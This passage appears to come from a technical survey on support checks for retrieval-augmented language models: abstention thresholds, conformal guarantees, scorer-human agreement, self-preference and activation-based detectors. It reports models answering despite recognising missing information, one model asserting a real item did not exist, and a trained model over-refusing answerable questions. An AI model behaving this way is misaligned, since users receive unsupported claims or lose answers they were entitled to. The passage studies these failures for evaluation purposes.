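Here σ converts any number into a probability, and "sufficient" is 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.80, the risk is 20% with sufficient passages and 40% without. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 30%, the system answers when the passages are sufficient and declines when they aren't. At a confidence of 0.98, the risk without sufficient passages falls to 28%, so the system answers even then.

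That suits a service whose aim is correct answers, but one that promises a source for every statement should require sufficient context and use confidence only as an additional check. The sufficiency label can also be wrong. To reduce computation, Joren and colleagues split long contexts into chunks and count the context as sufficient if any one chunk is. This misses cases where two chunks each contain half of the answer.

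### Declining and the risk of more searching

Newer models still decline too rarely, and extra searches can make this worse. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable ones are about features added after the date of the searchable documents, and mostly after the models' training too.

| Searches | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
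|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two more if the model judges the passages insufficient | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first search made models decline more often, whereas the 2024 models declined less often once they had passages. The studies used different measures, as Joren and colleagues counted every refusal on questions that have answers, and Thakur and colleagues counted only justified refusals. The *Minecraft* passages can also make it clear that the answer is missing. For a question about how many armor points copper horse armor gives, the passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and one model correctly replied that they did not contain the answer.

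Later searches bring more text that looks relevant. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't show whether the new queries or the extra text caused the overall drop, since giving models ten passages at once instead of five also made them decline less often.

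*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions that have no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search reduced the average share of these questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at declining the unanswerable ones. Models declined more often when the results included evidence that the answer was unknown. It therefore makes sense to search again only for a specific missing fact, and to let the model decline after any search.

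Leaving the decision to the answering model is risky. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognise that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway, and reports that leading models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Software that blocks drafts with support ratings below a threshold doesn't rely on the model to act on what it has recognised.

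A refusal should also say that the sources found don't give the answer, not that the item doesn't exist, because an item missing from the passages may still exist. Qwen3 32B's answer to a question about copper horse armor was that the item didn't exist and would give 0 points. The correct number is 4.

A system can also decline too often. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to decline, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models differed greatly in how often they declined despite having enough information. Developers who set a threshold therefore need to measure both how often the system answers unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones.

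### Setting a threshold on labelled drafts

To set a threshold, a developer collects drafts from real questions and has people label whether the passages support each one. The scorer rates the same drafts, and the developer counts what would pass at different thresholds. In this invented example, people judged 140 of 200 drafts to be supported:

| Threshold | Supported drafts that pass | Unsupported drafts that pass | Unsupported share of accepted answers | Coverage |
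|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 24 | 15% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 105 | 9 | 8% | 57% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. At 0.5, the system accepts 133 + 24 = 157 of 200 drafts, or 79%. Of those 157, 24 (15%) are unsupported.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 blocks 15 more unsupported drafts but also 28 more supported ones. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if accepting an unsupported answer is at least about 1.9 times (28/15) as bad as rejecting a supported one. A medical service would probably choose 0.8, and a tool that suggests articles to read might choose 0.5.

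At a threshold of 0.8, the system rejects 86 drafts, 35 of which are supported. It could revise each rejected draft or search again, and decline to answer only if the new draft is also rejected. The developer would then have to label the final answers too, because revised drafts may have a different error rate at the same score.

With only 200 drafts, the error rates are rough. Nine errors in 114 accepted answers is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 14%. The result will also look too good if the developer tries many thresholds on these drafts and reports the best one. A fairer test uses one set of drafts to choose the threshold and another to measure the error rate.

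### Adding a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of setting thresholds that comes with a statistical guarantee. Jenkins and Cardei use it to choose which passages to show with a claim. Their conformal evidence sets work like this:

1. People label which retrieved passages support each of a set of claims.
2. An entailment model rates every passage. For each claim, the software takes the highest entailment probability among the passages that really support it.
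3. The software sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of claims, α is the accepted error rate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new claim, the system keeps every passage whose probability is at or above the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 labelled claims and the accepted error rate is 10%, so k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the new claim resembles the others, its best supporting passage is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the top 18, and so reaches the threshold, is 18/20, or 90%.

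This reasoning depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the labelled claims and the new one carries no information. In practice, the new claim has to come from the same mix of topics, sources and search results as the labelled claims. The search must also have found at least one supporting passage. Under these conditions, the set will include a supporting passage at least 90% of the time, although a poor entailment model will need larger sets to achieve this.

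The guarantee doesn't mean that every passage in the set supports the claim. In the main test, on claims paired with different revisions of Wikipedia text, the sets included a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one. The average set had 3.26 passages, and on average fewer than half of a set's passages supported the claim.

A second threshold, set in the same way, selects passages that contradict the claim. If both sets are empty, the system declines to give a verdict. Otherwise, the verdict follows the set with the strongest passage. The guarantee doesn't cover these verdicts. In a small live test, the system gave a verdict on all 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them among the retrieved passages. The threshold for support was probably too low for this purpose, since it accepted any passage with an entailment probability of about 0.08 or more. A developer who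 wants the system to decline needs a separate threshold, tested on claims without evidence.

Other methods apply the guarantee to the answer itself. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. The method finds the lowest threshold for each labelled answer at which all the remaining claims are factual, then uses these values to set the threshold for new answers. A 90% target means a 90% chance that everything left in the answer is factual, which is stricter than having 90% of the claims correct. A system can meet the target by deleting nearly everything, so *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also measures how often any claims remain.

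### Why a threshold can fail on another source

The share of accepted answers that are unsupported can rise even if the threshold stays the same and the scorer is as good as before. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.8 accepts 75% of supported drafts and 15% of unsupported ones. Suppose a less complete document collection supports only 100 of 200 drafts instead of 140. The same threshold then accepts 75 supported drafts and 15 unsupported ones, so 15/90, or 17%, of accepted answers are unsupported, about twice the original 8%.

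Scores can also shift between datasets. Jenkins and Cardei used the same entailment model on two sets of claims about Wikipedia, with a target of finding a supporting passage for 90% of claims. The threshold was a probability of about 0.08 on VitaminC, which contains different revisions of the same text, and about 0.60 on FEVER, an older fact-checking set. With the FEVER threshold, the system found a supporting passage for only 77.9% of VitaminC claims. The more lenient VitaminC threshold exceeded the target on FEVER, at 93.5%.

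Even claims from one source can be too varied for a single threshold to meet its target. With a threshold set on other FEVER claims, the system found a supporting passage for 83.3% of claims, below the target of 90%. The shortfall was larger for contradicting passages, where it found one for 67.3% of claims against a target of 80%. Separate thresholds for groups of Wikipedia pages raised the 83.3% to 86.9%. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) found that the guarantee for their own passage selection did not hold in general, because exchangeability also depended on how the retriever was set up.

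In all these cases, the developer can label new examples from the source that the system will use and set the threshold again. A new threshold can make the system more cautious, but if the scorer becomes worse at telling good cases from bad ones, only a better scorer can restore the lost accuracy. Pu tested how often BeliefRAG's estimate ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't, where 50% is chance. It did so 77.5% of the time with Wikipedia passages and 65.1% of the time with web snippets.

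## How well the ratings agree with human judgement

A threshold or ranking rule works only if high scores go to drafts that a careful reader would also call supported. Asai and colleagues tested this for Self-RAG by judging 20 randomly chosen cases under the same instruction as GPT-4. They agreed with GPT-4's support label in 18 of them (90%). Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

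Self-RAG's own labels are less directly tied to human judgement than GPT-4's, because its critic learned from GPT-4 and its generator learned from the critic. The critic matched GPT-4's support labels 93.5% of the time. If GPT-4 were right in 90% of cases, the critic's accuracy could be anywhere from 83.5%, if every disagreement were a new error, to 96.5%, if every disagreement corrected one of GPT-4's errors. Asai and colleagues also had annotators check a small sample of the generator's outputs, and the annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

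### Agreement with another model

Developers often test a scorer against another model's labels because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. But if both models make the same error, the test counts it as agreement.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how much labels from a language model can distort a scorer's measured accuracy. Their test set, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied passages. Human annotators labelled each sentence, with up to six votes per item, and an answer failed if any sentence contradicted the passages or added something they didn't mention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given three solved examples in the prompt, scored the answers with 93.0% accuracy against labels from a language model, but only 73.8% against the human labels. The model labels probably came from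 Claude as well, without the examples, so this gap may be close to the worst case.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, and found no statistically reliable difference between them in judging factual support. A cheap scorer may therefore do as well as an expensive one. But the same problem limits this result, because a panel of six language models supplied the reference labels, and an error that all six made would count as the right answer.

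### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of a prompted model, GPT-4o, with trained human assessors. It uses answers from 45 submissions to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups submit systems for a common evaluation. For each sentence in an answer, the assessors and GPT-4o labelled the support from the first cited passage as full, partial or none.

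On 6,742 pairs that the assessors labelled without seeing GPT-4o's choice, the two agreed 56% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Given how often each side used each label, random labelling would produce about 34% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

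For a support check, the more useful question is what people thought of the sentences that GPT-4o accepted. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

| GPT-4o's label | Share of pairs | Human label: full | Human label: partial | Human label: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 46% | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Partial support | 36% | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| No support | 18% | 8% | 16% | 76% |

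If a system had accepted only sentences rated "full support", a third of those it accepted would have lacked full support by the assessors' standard. The "partial" label carried almost no information, since assessors rated more of the pairs given that label "none" than "partial".

The assessors made mistakes too. One person re-judged 537 of the disagreements from this round and a second round described below. On the first-round pairs, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. If this person had also accepted every label that GPT-4o and the original assessor agreed on, GPT-4o would have been right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. Both figures are optimistic, but they suggest that the 56% agreement rate understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

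Thakur and colleagues traced some of the human errors to careless reading. One assessor gave "no support" to a sentence saying Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Others accepted sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew the facts. The support prompts described earlier forbid models to use outside knowledge this way, and people apparently find the rule hard to follow too.

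In the second round, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. They probably deferred to the label, although the topics were also different and may explain part of the increase. The same concern applies to *LLMpedia* (2026), which showed experts a model's verdict on each claim and asked whether they agreed. Studies that collect human judgements this way are likely to overstate how good the scorer is.

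### When averages agree and single ratings do not

GPT-4o was much better at ranking the TREC submissions than at labelling single sentences. Rankings based on its labels correlated with those based on the assessors' labels at 0.79 or higher (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Errors in both directions partly cancel when an evaluator averages hundreds of labels.

Average ratings can agree closely even when individual ratings do not. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Human raters and GPT-5.4 scored how well the retrieved text supported the answers on a scale from 0 to 2, and their averages were 1.63 and 1.67. Kappa for the individual ratings was only 0.40. In *LLMpedia*, the model labelled 33 claims as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as undecided, while the experts' totals were 37, 24 and 38. Such differences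 may be acceptable when estimating an overall error rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but a system that decides whether to show a particular draft depends on the rating of that draft.

A scorer can also have high accuracy and still miss most unsupported answers. Huo and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo for a yes/no check in 2023 and inspected a sample of its verdicts. With passages from their better search method, 82 of 100 "Yes" verdicts and 90 of 100 "No" verdicts were right. But the model had answered "Yes" for 94% of the 4,039 answers. If the sample rates hold for all of them, about 900 answers were unsupported, and the model identified about 220 of those, or one in four. Its accuracy was then about 82%, compared with 78% for a scorer that always answered "Yes".

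Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on TRIVIA+. Without examples in the prompt, it caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful, and its accuracy was lower, at 74.9%.

### Scorers from 2026

Tests of newer models give agreement rates from below 70% to about 95%. Much of the spread comes from the material.

The strongest result comes from *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), in which models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Two annotators labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations on the three-level scale. DeepSeek's v4-flash model matched one of them on 91% of pairs and the other on 89%, and the annotators matched each other on 91%. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the model had labelled fully supported, but with so few pairs, the true error rate for that label could still be as high as about 10%. A short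 quotation is also far easier to check than a web page.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three models on about 100 claims labelled by each of two annotators. Agreement ranged from 80% to 90% with the first annotator and from 90% to 95% with the second. The models differed in strictness. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported, mostly borderline overstatements. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, accepting 14 claims that the same annotator considered unsupported and rejecting 6 that the annotator considered supported.

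Support is harder to rate in longer research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. One system's claims were hard to interpret, and without them agreement rose to 75%.

People don't always agree with each other on such material either. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) had three annotators rate answers about intelligence reports. All three gave the same rating for support 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.42. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most answers deserve the same rating. For example, two raters who each mark 90% of answers as supported would agree 82% of the time by chance. Across support and five other qualities, GPT-5.4 matched two of the annotators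 on 75% to 80% of ratings and the third, who was stricter, on 63%.

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) deliberately included difficult cases among 100 answers about biomedical claims. Two people and two models rated the answers, and at least three of the four agreed on only 45% of the ratings for evidence support. On cases like these, a developer can't treat one annotator's label as the truth, and needs several annotators and a plan made in advance for handling disagreements.

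### Which drafts scorers misjudge

Partial support causes the most trouble for every kind of scorer. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, tested entailment models and text-similarity measures on 12,681 human-labelled pairs of statements and citations. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scorer ranks a random better-supported pair above a random worse-supported one. Chance is 50%. The best overall, an entailment model called AutoAIS, scored as follows:

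| Pairs to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full support and no support | 92.7% |
| Full support and partial support | 82.3% |
| Partial support and no support | 74.2% |

One example is the statement that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies off the coast of Tasmania. The citation supports only the claim about humidity. Most of the words in the statement and the citation match, so most of the signals a scorer can use point towards support.

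Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, found the same pattern with about 100 questions on a company's staff handbook. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong one, and a partly correct one, such as the right opening hours but the wrong days. Every method picked out the correct answers with an F1 of at least 0.89 when the alternative was wrong, but the best method reached only 0.81 when the alternative was partly correct.

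Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes missed unsupported information at the end of a sentence and labelled the whole sentence fully supported. It also treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. Splitting a sentence into claims helps with missed information because the scorer has to rate the last claim separately, but it doesn't help with the confusion between related terms.

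Rating answers that contain dates and quantities requires judging which inferences are safe, and gpt-3.5-turbo made mistakes both ways in Huo and colleagues' tests. It accepted a 2019 population figure for an Indiana county because the passage gave a smaller figure for 2015. But it rejected an answer that Melinda Gates was 57 in 2021, although the natural inference from the passage, which gave her age in 2010 as 46, is that she was. Newer models would probably handle both cases. The distinction still matters, because a model prompted to allow no inference would reject the answer about Gates's age as well as the population figure.

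Scorers also confuse passages that contradict a claim with passages that don't address it. When Huo and colleagues' model labelled a claim "Contradictory", it was right in only 61 of 100 cases, compared with 83 for "Supported" and 90 for "Neither". In *LLMpedia*, experts likewise agreed with the model least often on refuted claims. This confusion does little harm if the system drops every unsupported claim anyway, but more if a reported conflict makes the system discard a passage or change a true statement.

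Long evidence lowers accuracy even when nothing else changes. On TRIVIA+, where F1 measures how well a scorer finds unfaithful answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.71 with fewer than 1,000 characters of passages and 0.62 with more than 5,000. Current models process long texts better, but Chen and colleagues found a drop for every scorer they tested. Developers should therefore test scorers on passages as long as those their system retrieves.

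### Should a model rate its own draft?

Using the same model to write the draft answer and rate the passages is convenient, but one reason to doubt its ratings is self-preference, a tendency to rate its own text higher. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) lists several studies that found self-preference in open-ended comparisons, such as choosing the better of two essays or chat replies. The effect is hard to isolate because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better, or because it gives high ratings to any text in a familiar style, whoever wrote it.

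The other reason is that a model often cannot find its own mistakes by reviewing its work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, reported that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Developers have since trained reasoning models to check their work, so the result may not hold for these models. The difficulty remains when the mistake is a false fact learned in training, because the model relies on the same training when it checks.

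A retrieved passage changes this because it is outside feedback. The scorer can check when the Court decided *Brown* by comparing "1954" with the date in the passage, without recalling the date itself. Style matters less in such a comparison, and the rating can be checked against the passage.

For each of 275 questions, Selvam and Ghosh changed one fact in every accompanying passage that contained it. In one case, they changed the 2024 rise in attendance at women's basketball games from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, so many answers repeated the false value. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told about the change or which model had written the answer.

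When an answer repeated a planted error, the model that wrote it caught the error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two models did. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. Which model did the scoring mattered more. Gemini caught the most planted errors, between 85% and 91%, regardless of which model wrote the answer. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper that Selvam and Ghosh cite, also found no significant self-preference in this setting.

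It is harder to dismiss the finding that, on answers that avoided the planted error, models flagged their own text 4.3 points less often than other models did. Selvam and Ghosh argue against reading this as leniency, because the label recorded only the planted error while the scorers were looking for any error. A reviewer examined 25 of these flags and found 22 valid. But if most of the flags were valid, a model that raised fewer of them on its own answers may have missed real errors. The same reviewer, though, found no missed errors in 31 answers that a scorer had passed. These samples are too small to show whether models were lenient towards their own answers.

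The design also leaves out the case that worries people most, because the false value came from an altered passage and not from the model's training. In ordinary use, many unsupported claims come from training. The model that wrote "nine votes to none" may rate that claim as supported because its training data included the number of justices.

Switching to another company's model only partly solves the problem, because models are trained on much of the same text. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B re-judge pairs on which GPT-4o and a human assessor had disagreed, its labels agreed much more with GPT-4o's (κ = 0.60 in the first round) than with the assessor's (κ = −0.20). Careless assessors may explain some of that gap, but the independent human judge agreed with GPT-4o much less than Llama did (κ = 0.29).

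### General models, small models and entailment models

A small trained scorer can perform about as well as a large general one. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on labelled examples and compared it with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On TRIVIA+, Claude had an F1 of 0.69 and the Mistral model had 0.66. On RAGTruth, an older set with shorter passages, the Mistral model had the higher F1, 0.67 to 0.62.

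In Cheung's handbook test, two small models working together beat ChatGPT by 11% at separating correct answers from partly correct ones. Part of that lead may come from differences in method. ChatGPT returned only a yes or no for the whole answer, while the small models rated each sentence separately and returned probabilities. Cheung then chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the test questions.

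These tests don't compare the model that wrote the draft, a different general model and an entailment model on the same drafts, so they can't rank the three. Zhang and colleagues' AUC of 92.7% for an entailment model isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 56% agreement, because the AUC excludes partial support and the agreement figure requires the exact label out of three. A developer who has to choose can test all three on a few hundred labelled drafts from the intended system. If the results are close, a separate scorer is safer because its errors are less likely to coincide with those of the model that wrote the draft.

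### How selection multiplies errors

An error rate measured on single drafts is too optimistic for a system that generates several and keeps the best. If an unsupported draft passes the check with probability p, and n such drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft has a 10% chance of getting through (p = 10%), the chance that at least one does is 27% with three drafts and 65% with ten. At TREC, GPT-4o gave "full support" to about 27% of the pairs that assessors had labelled partial or none. At that rate, the chance is about 60% with three drafts and 95% with ten.

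Drafts from one model are rarely independent. If all ten repeat the same false claim in similar words, they will probably all pass or all fail, and the chance that at least one wrongly passes stays near 10%. With varied drafts, that chance is closer to 65%. Some methods vary the drafts deliberately, as Speculative RAG does by giving each one different documents. This gives the scorer more good drafts to choose from, but also more chances to make a mistake.

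Choosing the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the scorer overrates, although a supported draft can still beat an unsupported one that passes. Suppose ten drafts all deserve a score of 0.50, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.65. Rewriting a draft until it passes has a similar effect, since each new version is another chance for the scorer to overrate it.

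Checking the winning draft with a second scorer that had no part in choosing it reduces the risk of accepting an unsupported answer. If each scorer passes 10% of unsupported drafts and their errors are unrelated, both pass the same one only 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten unsupported drafts gets through then falls from 65% to about 10%. Two language models with similar training will not reduce the risk this much, as the similar results from Llama and GPT-4o suggest. An entailment model is a better second check, as is a person for the answers that matter most.

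### Reading the model's internal activations

All the scorers so far work from text. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, instead use the activations of the model that writes the answer, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Their method has four steps:

1. As the model writes, software records the activations for the answer's tokens in the middle-to-late layers and averages the most informative ones into a single vector, a.
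2. A small embedding model turns the retrieved passages into another vector, and a simple linear formula converts it to the same size as the first. Call the result e.
3. The software computes the distance between the two.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold set on 200 labelled examples, the software flags the answer as unsupported.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)]

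Σ measures how much the vectors usually vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors usually vary little. An answer on the right topic may therefore be close to the passages by ordinary distance but far from them by this one.

These are the results for answers by Llama 3 8B to PubMedQA's biomedical questions:

| Method | AUC | Added delay |
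|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted for a verdict | 0.948 | About 5.3 seconds |
| LatentAudit | 0.942 | 0.77 milliseconds |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with ten new ones | 0.871 | About 28.5 seconds |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.722 | None |

LatentAudit scored within 0.006 of GPT-4o and was nearly 7,000 times faster. Most of the speed difference comes from sending a request to an outside service and waiting for the reply, so LatentAudit's advantage would be smaller against a small scorer running on the developer's own hardware. Word probability performed poorly, which is a reason for caution about methods that use it as one of their scores.

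The accuracy figures warrant more caution than the reported speed because no human labels were involved. Yu and colleagues made the unsupported cases by replacing the retrieved passages with contradictory ones. Chen and colleagues found that artificial errors can be far easier to detect than natural ones. Their trained Mistral model had an F1 of 0.996 on a set of false answers that a model had written on request, but no more than 0.67 on answers with natural errors.

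In a harder test, Yu and colleagues included cases where the passages supported only part of the answer. On the two-step questions of HotpotQA, the AUC for Llama 3 was 0.99 for telling faithful answers from contradicted ones, but 0.86 for telling them from partly supported ones. Partial support is therefore hard to detect from activations, as it is from text. Chen and colleagues also tested ReDeEP, another method that uses a model's internals, on TRIVIA+. With Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the prompted scorer, and between 14% and 22% of the answers came with passages too long for it to process.

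LatentAudit also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with models that developers can reach only through a provider's interface. It gives one score for the whole answer without showing which claim failed, so a system can't use it to revise a draft or write a new search query. It is fast enough to check every answer first, and the system can then send the doubtful ones to a slower scorer that checks each claim.

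## Whether the check makes unsupported answers rarer

A support check is worth running only if it leaves users with fewer unsupported claims. Of the six systems that earlier sections describe in most detail, researchers tested only Self-RAG and VeriCite for this. The tests of the other four, Speculative RAG, PAVE, Self-MedRAG and BeliefRAG, measured how well answers matched reference answers, but an answer can be correct without any support from the passages.

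### What to measure

Five outcome measures matter here:

- **Answer accuracy:** the share of questions answered correctly. Many tests count an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.
- **Citation recall:** the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that contribute to that support.
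- **Factual precision:** the share of facts in an answer that a trusted reference such as Wikipedia confirms, whether or not the system retrieved that text.
- **Share of unsupported claims:** the share of claims that the retrieved passages do not establish.

None of the tests of the six systems reports the share of unsupported claims, but citation recall gives a rough estimate. If recall is 80%, the citations fail to support about 20% of the sentences, although another retrieved passage may support some of those sentences.

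Accuracy can rise while the number of unsupported answers stays the same. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, of which 70 answers are correct and 45 are unsupported. A check then leads the model to replace eight wrong, unsupported answers with correct ones from its training that the retrieved passages also don't support. Accuracy rises to 78%, but 45 answers are still unsupported.

Tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, show that a model can answer accurately without passages to support its answers. When Pu compared nine methods on 100 of these questions, the best score came from a model that received no documents, so none of its answers had a supporting passage. It scored 0.766 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and BeliefRAG scored 0.716. Asai and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 74.3% to 65.7% when it received passages.

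The share of unsupported claims can mislead too, because a system can lower it by making fewer claims. If an answer has ten claims and three are unsupported, cutting it to two supported claims reduces the share from 30% to zero, but the user loses five supported claims. A fair test therefore needs to measure completeness as well as support.

### Self-RAG's results from 2023

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with a Llama 2 7B model tuned on the same questions and answers, but without passages or reflection tokens. Both models received retrieved passages during the test. The table gives their results on ASQA, a set of questions that need paragraph-length answers. Correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's answer. The last column gives factual precision on biographies.

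| Model, with passages | Citation precision | Citation recall | Correctness | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B tuned on the same data | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 | 78.2 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 | 81.2 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 | 80.2 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 | Not reported |

Self-RAG 7B's answers were no more correct than the comparison model's, but its citations scored 66.9 against 5.0. That gap overstates what the support check contributed. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, which then serves as the citation. The comparison model had to write its own citations, and its training data contained no passages to cite. That model's sentences may have matched the passages much more often than its citation scores suggest.

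ChatGPT had no trained support check, but it had higher citation recall than either Self-RAG model, and its answers contained many more of the expected facts. So even in 2023, a more capable model could match a small one that had a trained check.

On biographies, retrieval improved factual precision much more than reflection did. Retrieved passages alone raised the score of an untuned Llama 2 7B from 44.5 to 78.0, and Self-RAG 7B scored only about three points higher. Self-RAG 7B also did slightly better than the 13B version. Asai and colleagues attribute results like this to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter, more precisely grounded text.

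Asai and colleagues also took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly and checked whether the answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages. It was missing for only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15% to 20% for Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models.

The result doesn't cover wrong answers, which are more likely to be unsupported. A matching string is weak evidence of support, since a passage can contain "1954" as the date of something else. Self-RAG may also have learned to copy from passages because its training text included them, whether or not the support labels helped.

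Asai and colleagues isolated the effect of the support score by removing it from the ranking of candidate sentences and changing nothing else. Results on ASQA got worse, but the test used only 150 ASQA questions and a version of Self-RAG trained on 50,000 examples, about a third of the full set. With so few questions, sampling error alone can reach eight points on a right-or-wrong measure. A model trained without reflection tokens also did much worse on all three test sets, so some of the benefit probably comes from training rather than from the ranking.

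Giving the support score more weight makes citations more precise but the text less fluent. Asai and colleagues measured fluency with MAUVE, which compares generated text statistically with human writing. A higher weight may therefore suit a reference tool better than a conversational assistant.

People also reviewed a small sample of Self-RAG's answers and found that they were often plausible and supported. Asai and colleagues left out answers that the model had rated as unsupported or based on an irrelevant passage, so the review covers only answers that passed the model's own check. Without a comparison group, it can't show how much the check helped.

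### Other groups' runs of Self-RAG

Wang and colleagues ran Self-RAG on Mistral 7B, a newer model than Llama 2, as a rival to Speculative RAG. They compared its accuracy with that of ordinary RAG using Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of the model tuned to follow instructions:

| Test | Ordinary RAG, Mistral 7B Instruct | Self-RAG, Mistral 7B | Ordinary RAG, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
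| TriviaQA | 67.11% | 64.84% | 73.91% |
| PopQA (rare facts) | 42.17% | 52.68% | 53.68% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 17.99% | 21.72% | 29.42% |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 42.15% | 72.44% | 63.63% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 47.70% | 74.91% | 78.41% |

Self-RAG did better than ordinary RAG with a model of the same size on every test except TriviaQA. The larger Mixtral model, with no support check, beat Self-RAG on every test except PubHealth.

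The biggest gains, on PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, probably come more from training data than from checking. Self-RAG's training data includes fact-checking claims and easier science questions from a companion set to ARC-Challenge. In Asai and colleagues' tests, an untuned Llama 2 7B scored 30.0% on PubHealth with retrieved passages. Tuning it on the same data as Self-RAG, but without reflection tokens, raised the score to 64.3%, and Self-RAG reached 72.4%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without any support labels. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues' medical version lost only 1.3 points of accuracy without its reflection tokens.

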